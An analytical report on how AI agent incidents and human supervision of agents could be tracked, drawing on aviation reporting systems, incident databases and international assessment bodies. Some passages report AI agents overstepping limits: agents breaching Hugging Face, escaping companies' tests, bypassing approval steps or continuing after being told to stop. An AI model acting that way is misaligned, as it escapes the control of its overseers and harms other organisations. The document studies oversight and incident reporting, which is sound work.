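Pilots who broke a rule have a further reason to report, because the FAA waives the penalty, such as a suspended licence, though it can still find that they committed a violation. To qualify, they must file within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it, according to AOPA. NASA lists other conditions, including that the violation was inadvertent and that the pilot has had no other in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get neither confidentiality nor a waiver, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

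The waiver is harder for pilots to predict than these rules suggest. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* describes a pilot who flew into cloud without approval, came close to another aircraft and reported it to NASA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties, refused him the waiver because he could have foreseen the weather. The FAA's published policy doesn't mention foreseeability.

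### What a fall in reports can mean

As with drug side effects, nobody knows what share of events people report, and that share changes.

Confidential reports can fall in number even when reportable events increase. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a reporting programme that received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, a fall of 30%, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Those counts would fit a 14% rise in events, from 350 to 400, if crews reported 60% of events in January and 36.5% in June.

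ACSF suggested that winter weather might have raised the January figure, that safety might have improved, or that fewer people might be taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation could be the more likely explanation because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. That is weak evidence, since NASA's reporters are a much larger and more varied group.

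A year later, ACSF (2026) argued that its two largest categories, altitude deviations and aircraft coming too close together, now contain enough reports for their trends to be meaningful. A large sample reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct for a change in people's willingness to report. Dividing by the number of flights wouldn't either, since that would give reports per flight rather than events per flight. ACSF's overall conclusion, that the reports show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed, is sounder.

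### How airlines pool recorder data

In 2007, the FAA and the aviation industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines voluntarily contribute flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data. By September 2020, 41 airlines were contributing, and the FAA estimated that they operated 99% of American airline flights.

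Under ASIAS rules, each airline keeps ownership of its data, and no other participant can open it. An airline can compare its results with an anonymous average for the group, while joint safety teams from government and industry follow trends across all participants. Nobody may use the data to punish anyone. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an early safeguard that encrypted data aboard the aircraft and kept any link to people's identities on a third party's server. Analysts could match flights with the weather without learning the airline, flight number or pilot.

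The recordings can measure rates because nobody has to decide whether an event is worth reporting. For example, a pilot may report landing too fast because it was frightening, but the recorders store the speed of every landing. If 2,400 of 120,000 landings exceed a set speed limit in one year and 2,100 of 140,000 do in the next, the rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. The analyst still has to use the same limit and the same airlines in both years.

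Flight recorders show what happened much better than why it happened. A fast landing could result from a late instruction, a tailwind or a tired crew, and the pilot's account may be the only evidence of the cause. ASIAS therefore combines safety reports with recorder and radar data.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

Good measurement does not ensure that anyone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB later found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes there between October 2021 and December 2024, according to WFDD, a public radio station. There were 944,179 commercial flights to or from the airport in that period, or about 16 events per 1,000 flights. In 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally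 and less than 200 feet vertically.

The government already had much of the evidence. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB's chairwoman cites FAA traffic data containing 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes since 2018. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not analyse such data sufficiently or act in time. As late as 2021, the FAA did not give its own airline inspectors access to national trends from ASIAS.

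The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, and it took little part in safety reporting. The NTSB found that the Army's safety staff had failed to deal with helicopters that routinely flew above the route's authorised altitude. ASIAS covered nearly all airline flights, but the other aircraft in this collision was an Army helicopter. A pool of data from the largest AI developers could have the same weakness if their agents interacted with agents running on open-weight models that nobody monitors.

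### Public collections of AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of NASA's system, but it does have two large public collections of incidents. Editors of one, the AI Incident Database, write entries based on published reports, mostly news stories. Each entry must describe a specific event in which someone was harmed, or nearly was, and which probably would not have happened in the same way without AI.

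The database gained 109 entries between February and April 2026, and 148 between May and July. This 36% rise is weak evidence that AI was causing more harm, because the number of new entries depends partly on how editors spend their time. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that, in the first period, the editor was searching Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed. For the second, Atherton (2026) warns that some entries came from older reporting and that editors' searches had produced clusters, including one from Kosovo.

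The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, instead uses software to detect incidents in a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. This method is easier to repeat than an editor's searches, but it measures news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

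The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is the wrong measure of safety because its denominator is the amount of AI news, not the number of times people used AI. If stories about incidents doubled while all AI news tripled because of a stock market boom, the share would fall by a third.

Neither collection is likely to include an ordinary near miss, such as an agent that almost deleted a firm's customer records before a colleague stopped it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public accounts exclude the agent's written reasoning and browser history. Without these, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood its user or followed malicious instructions on a web page.

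### Confidential channels between companies

In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information through a confidential channel at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three subjects: flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Members have shared material such as collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how members use the channel unclear. The channel is probably useful for warning rivals about a new attack, but the agreement doesn't cover routine information on how customers supervise agents.

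A second channel, closer to the aviation model, is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed on 4 August 2026. It is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act in Congress. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent. In early September, the proposal was still open for comment on the alliance's website (*AI security has to be built in the open*).

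Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft rules. Members would report an AI system that broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses, and preserve the prompts, tool calls and permissions involved. They would file a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, a public one within 30 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

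Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around the model is the equivalent of a flight recorder. The comparison is a good one, but it combines two separate parts of aviation safety, flight recorders and NASA's reporting system, which relies on written reports. SAFE would give its analysts better evidence than NASA gets. It would also require more of members, who would have to hand over detailed records of their failures without formal legal protection.

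In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

| Collection | Where its information comes from | Who can read it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports that editors find or readers submit | Anyone | Events that nobody made public |
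| OECD monitor | News articles, found by software | Anyone | Events that the news did not cover |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Members | Other developers, and how people use agents |
| SAFE (draft) | Participating organisations | Members, with some findings made public | Non-members, and incidents unrelated to security |

### Who would report on agents, and to whom

A confidential system for reporting agent failures should accept reports from three groups, because each sees different failures. Users notice when an agent does something they did not ask for. Engineers at AI companies see problems in testing and internal use, often before a product's release. Companies that deploy agents can connect an action to its later consequences.

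The definition of an event should be broader than SAFE's. It could cover cases where an agent exceeded its user's instructions, bypassed an approval step or continued after someone told it to stop. It should also include human mistakes that caused no harm. Suppose an accountant approves a batch of 40 payments without noticing that one is going to the wrong company, and her bank blocks it. An analyst who received similar reports from users of several products might find that the products' approval screens all hid the payee's name, and could alert every developer. Like drug reports, these reports would not show how often agents work unattended without trouble.

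The body receiving the reports should have no power to punish and no products to sell. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, partly inspired by NASA's system. NASA is a reasonable candidate to run such a hub because it already runs a similar reporting system for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration. CAISI has more AI expertise, but some bills before Congress would make it part of a regulator, and engineers might then hesitate to report to it candidly.

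Accascina's main criticism of SAFE is that it has no counterpart to NASA. Governments could only observe, and he found no international public institution in the draft. He would like bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories of incident and distribute the lessons, without access to the confidential reports. He also argues that a company should be able to correct errors and point out risks, but should not be the only one to decide whether a lesson is safe to publish. This limit is sensible, because a company could easily present an embarrassing lesson as a security concern.

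### What reporters would need

A waiver of government penalties would do little for an AI engineer, who has no licence to lose. The bigger dangers are dismissal and a lawsuit for revealing confidential information, and the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may have made both seem more likely. The law would have to protect engineers from both when they report in good faith to the named body. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation, where thousands of pilots use the same airports. Perhaps a dozen people work on a particular unreleased model, so a detailed account could identify its author even without a name. The analysts could wait until they had several similar reports and publish only what the reports had in common.

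Independent researchers need protection too. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) argues that many do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers, because they lack legal protection and a central place to send reports. The paper proposes standard legal terms for developers to adopt and a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

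Protecting companies is more contentious. A reader who replied to Accascina doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after agents had escaped from several companies' tests. The reader also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, while outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when the company discloses it. A company therefore gives up more than a pilot does by reporting, and is more likely to go undetected if it stays silent. As a compromise based on the FAA's conditions, a regulator could reduce the fine when a company promptly reports an inadvertent failure. The violation would stay on record, cases of serious harm would not qualify, and victims could still sue.

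The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI, a research organisation, disagree about whether companies should have to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, because broad mandates could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends including near misses in mandatory reporting and trialling legal protection for those who report candidly. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that even this breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

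Mandatory and confidential reporting suit different events. When an AI agent breaks into another company's system, it usually leaves records that an investigator can check, so a regulator can enforce a duty to report. If an accountant approves a payment without reading it, only she knows, and a legal duty would not make her admit it. Aviation makes a similar distinction by keeping accidents out of NASA's confidential reporting system.

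### Flight recorders for agents

An equivalent of ASIAS would measure supervision across all sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Developers and large customers would send records to a trusted third party, which would calculate figures such as how many of every 1,000 payments were unapproved. A bank might learn that its agents made 80 unapproved payments per 1,000, compared with an average of 50 across all banks, without seeing any other bank's figure.

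Unlike Sentinel, ASIAS pools data in one place. That is easier to accept for altitudes and speeds than for transcripts full of customers' code and correspondence, so an agent's "recorder" should send only coded fields, such as the permission setting and who approved the action. If every record carried an encrypted job number, pooling would also let the third party reconnect a job that an agent had divided among several companies' models, which Sentinel's method would not.

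Some evidence suggests the arrangement can work outside aviation. In 2012, MITRE helped the US health department launch a partnership, based on ASIAS, against health-care fraud. The partnership lets private insurers and government agencies share data through a trusted third party. Before AI companies could share data this way, they would have to agree on a common format for logging approvals.

ASIAS shares its benchmarks and metrics with participants through an online portal. If a pool for agents did the same, developers and banks would learn whether supervision was declining, but the public might not. The founding agreement should require the third party to publish the combined rates and their definitions.

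## Assessments by intergovernmental bodies

Governments have also set up international bodies to assess the evidence on AI. These bodies can give every country the same account of AI agents, including countries without their own AI institute. But their members mostly review other people's published studies, and few of those studies measure how closely people supervise agents.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

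The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026, and it explains how they produced it.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, so neither governments nor companies can veto a finding. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the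 report discusses.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN are on the published list of nominating bodies. The list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI agents are increasingly common across industries and can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They warn that agents fail more often on longer tasks, and that people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. These findings cover what agents can do and where companies deploy them, but not how often people approve or interrupt their work.

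The findings also became outdated quickly. The February report uses evidence published before December 2025, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) says the shift to agentic work began at the start of 2026. The report states that the best systems succeed 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours and that reliable automation of long tasks is not yet feasible. By May, METR was testing a model at the limit of what its tasks could measure, about 16 hours.

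### From a chart back to 67 agents

The report states that more agents "are being deployed in the real world", mostly for software engineering or operating a computer. The statement appears in a passage on developments since January 2025, beside a chart of major agents' release dates and functions. The chart comes from the first edition of the AI Agent Index, in which Casper and colleagues described 67 systems available at the end of 2024.

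The data therefore stop just before the period that the passage covers and cannot show what changed during 2025. They are also weak evidence of the earlier trend, because a survey of the systems available on one date omits those that have already shut down. Suppose companies released 20 agents in 2023 and 20 in 2024, but half of the 2023 group shut down before the survey. The chart would show 10 releases in 2023 and 20 in 2024, although the pace had not changed.

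The finding about software engineering and computer use also reflects the index's rules, which generally excluded platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. Despite the chart's flaws, more agents were almost certainly in use by February 2026. The developers' own usage studies are better evidence of this than the chart, though each covers only one company's product.

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 index, also helped write the safety report, so the report's use of his survey is not an independent check on the survey.

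The report's main contribution is its weighing of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues extend METR's trend to tasks lasting several days by 2030, but add that the trend is based on an 80% success rate, which is probably too low for many professional settings, and that the test tasks don't involve the incomplete information found in real projects. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%. A minister who had seen only METR's chart would not know about these limitations or the study. The report's new material consists of expert forecasts and scenarios for 2030, which are judgements about future capabilities rather than measurements of agents in use.

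### Why two citations are still one study

The safety report states that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. In July 2026, a UN panel of scientists gave a range of four to seven months (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026)). Both figures rest on METR's tests, so the panel's range is not independent evidence for the report's figure or for an acceleration.

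The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The safety report uses a six-year trend, while the panel's chart, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, shows a faster rate since October 2024. Neither assessment included its own tests of agents, so if METR's tasks give a misleading picture of progress, both assessments do too.

A second, independent measurement would have made the estimate of the doubling time more precise. If METR's estimate has a standard error of one month, for example, averaging it with an independent estimate of the same quality would cut the error to 1/√2 months, or about 0.7. Citing METR's estimate a second time does not reduce the error.

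Publications also drop details when they repeat a figure from elsewhere. The panel attributes its range to "one study" of "certain software tasks". The subheading of *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, attributes the figure to the panel itself and refers to "AI task complexity" in general. METR's own January revision had already put the recent doubling time at about three months, outside the panel's range, so METR's page was a better source for the current estimate.

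The two groups also share people. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the panel. So their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no people in common, even on questions of judgement.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to its *FAQ*, the panel's job is to synthesise existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It covers only non-military AI and cannot set rules.

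The Secretary-General recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five UN regions, with no more than two of any nationality, and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN staff support the panel but do not review or approve its findings.

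The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months. The report's most useful passages on tracking autonomy describe what is missing. The panel recommends following how AI behaves after release, partly through anonymised usage data from developers, but finds no common standard for analysing such data while protecting privacy. It also finds that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and that adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve results. It argues that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not just the model. These findings are sound and match the developers' own studies, but they do not replace the data.

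The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can move faster when it studies a single event. Its first brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, came out unedited on 21 September. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its finding that stopping this incident does not mean people can reliably control agents today. One incident can show that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is or whether it is becoming more common. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

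Bengio's two groups define loss of control differently. The brief defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, while the safety report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A breach that engineers halted could qualify under the brief's definition but not the report's. An annual count of such events could therefore include several or none, depending on the definition used.

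The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The meeting will be nine months after Anthropic made auto mode the default on some Claude Code plans.

### The OECD's definitions and company reports

The OECD released *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The paper tries to settle what an agent is by comparing existing definitions. It distinguishes an AI agent, which uses tools to pursue specific goals, from "agentic AI", which usually means several agents that divide up a larger job and work on it for longer with little supervision.

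Agreed terms would help every tracker, but the distinction between "AI agents" and "agentic AI" is based mainly on a system's structure, so trackers would still have to record supervision separately. A single agent that runs all night without approval is an "AI agent", while a team of agents that stops for approval every few minutes could count as "agentic AI".

The paper's evidence on uptake includes a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. An OECD blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reports that nearly half of respondents use agents or plan to. Combining current and planned use hides the trend. For example, if 30% used agents and 18% planned to, the total would be 48%. If most of the planners started using agents within a year, the split might become 45% and 3%. The total would still be 48%, although use would have risen by half. The post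 calls for more data on how people use agents in different sectors, and suggests classifying systems by level of autonomy, among other things.

The OECD has also used estimates of web traffic to measure chatbot use. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* describes this as a way to get more frequent data than official surveys provide. The method suits chatbots because people use them through a website or app, but it works less well for a coding agent, which may run for hours in a programmer's terminal without producing any visits to the developer's site.

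The OECD's most promising tool for tracking autonomy trends is its reporting framework for AI developers, which grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a G7 initiative. Companies voluntarily describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. In a July 2026 post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, Paula Goldman of Salesforce presents the framework as a way to make AI governance less fragmented. However, a company can describe its approach to human oversight at length without revealing how often anyone exercises it. The OECD could also ask for a few figures, such as the share of sessions that ran on auto-approve, along with the definition the company used. Answers would still be voluntary, but companies in different countries would be answering the same questions.

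### Joint tests of agents

Government AI institutes also test agents together through the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed its name and mandate to emphasise measurement at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* and Werner's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses the new name in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page it updated in June 2026.

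That page describes the network's third joint exercise, which Britain, Singapore and Japan led. The institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive information and how the agents handled fraud and cybersecurity tasks. AISI names nine participants, including Kenya and the European Commission but not the United States. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The network published the results in July 2025.

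Institutes that work together can test agents in more languages than any one of them could alone. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise* lists a common approach to multilingual testing among its aims. An agent that refuses to reveal a customer's address in English might reveal it in Japanese, and an English-only test would miss this.

But the exercise measured how agents behave on artificial tasks, so it does not record how they are supervised. Its purpose was to improve the tests rather than to repeat a fixed measurement, so it does not start a trend either. The network might contribute more by agreeing on terms, such as whether an automatic classifier's check counts as approval. It is well suited to this because its members are public bodies that specialise in measurement.

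### What the climate panel can draw on

The safety report took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*. Both assess published research and do none themselves, but the IPCC can draw on observations that other institutions have collected for decades.

The best-known record of atmospheric carbon dioxide began in 1958, when Charles David Keeling started taking measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The US government has run its own instruments there since 1974, so if one instrument drifts, the readings diverge and someone can find out why. Repeated citations of METR cannot provide this check.

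For AI agents, the equivalent records would look something like this:

| Climate record | Equivalent for agents | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at one station | One measure of supervision for one product, every month | Occasional studies by developers, with changing measures |
| Temperatures from thousands of stations | The same measure from many developers and customers | No shared definition |
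| Satellites, which check readings from the ground | Counts of agents by the websites they visit | Partial counts by private firms |
| Ice cores, which preserve past conditions | Old session logs that researchers can analyse again | Developers delete much of the content within weeks, or never store it |

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against online fraud, publishes one of the partial counts. In August 2026, 7.1% of the agent traffic it observed involved users' accounts, up from 6.4% in July, while the share that involved logging in fell from 7% to 5.5%. The company suggests that people still prefer to sign in themselves but are becoming more willing to let agents manage their accounts afterwards. These figures are unusually close to evidence on supervision, and they do not depend on any AI developer's cooperation. But a change over one month does not establish a trend, and the shares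 could change because HUMAN Security gained a large new customer.

The lack of historical records may be the hardest problem to fix. If researchers agree on a good measure of supervision in 2028, they will want to apply it to 2026, but much of the evidence will be gone. Developers could preserve some of it by keeping coded records of supervision instead of transcripts.

Climate assessments can also appear years apart because the trends they describe unfold over decades. But a company can switch a default setting overnight and change how millions of people supervise an agent. Assessments of agents would need a data series that is updated more often than experts write reports explaining it.

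### Legitimacy and dependence on hosts

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the findings but also lets them bargain over the wording. Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment, which avoids most of that bargaining. The experts still make some compromises among themselves. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a disputed finding may be vaguer than its strongest supporters would like.

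Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the UN panel lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The panel has an advantage in political legitimacy over an index or an evaluator. Governments in Africa and South-East Asia helped appoint its members, so they have less reason to suspect that a company or a rival state chose the conclusions.

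Both bodies depend on a few supporters for money or staff. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, supply the safety report's secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The UN panel says it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which it thanks. A supporter that disliked a report could reduce its help without changing the text. The UN panel has the firmer legal basis, since a General Assembly resolution requires an annual report. However, all 40 members started their three-year terms together, so the panel could lose most of its experience at once in 2029, which staggered terms would prevent.

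Neither body collects users' data or has the power to obtain it, so neither exposes it. The UN panel notes that even governments' own experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, and the panel has less leverage than those governments.

The panel could still influence what data others collect. Its July report lists subjects, ranging from productivity to the AI supply chain, on which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. The list omits how closely people supervise agents, although the report explains that nobody has made oversight measurable. The panel could name a missing statistic without breaching its duty to avoid prescribing policy. If it used the 2027 report to define an unapproved action and request figures on how often such actions occur in each industry, national statistics offices in interested countries could survey businesses about them.
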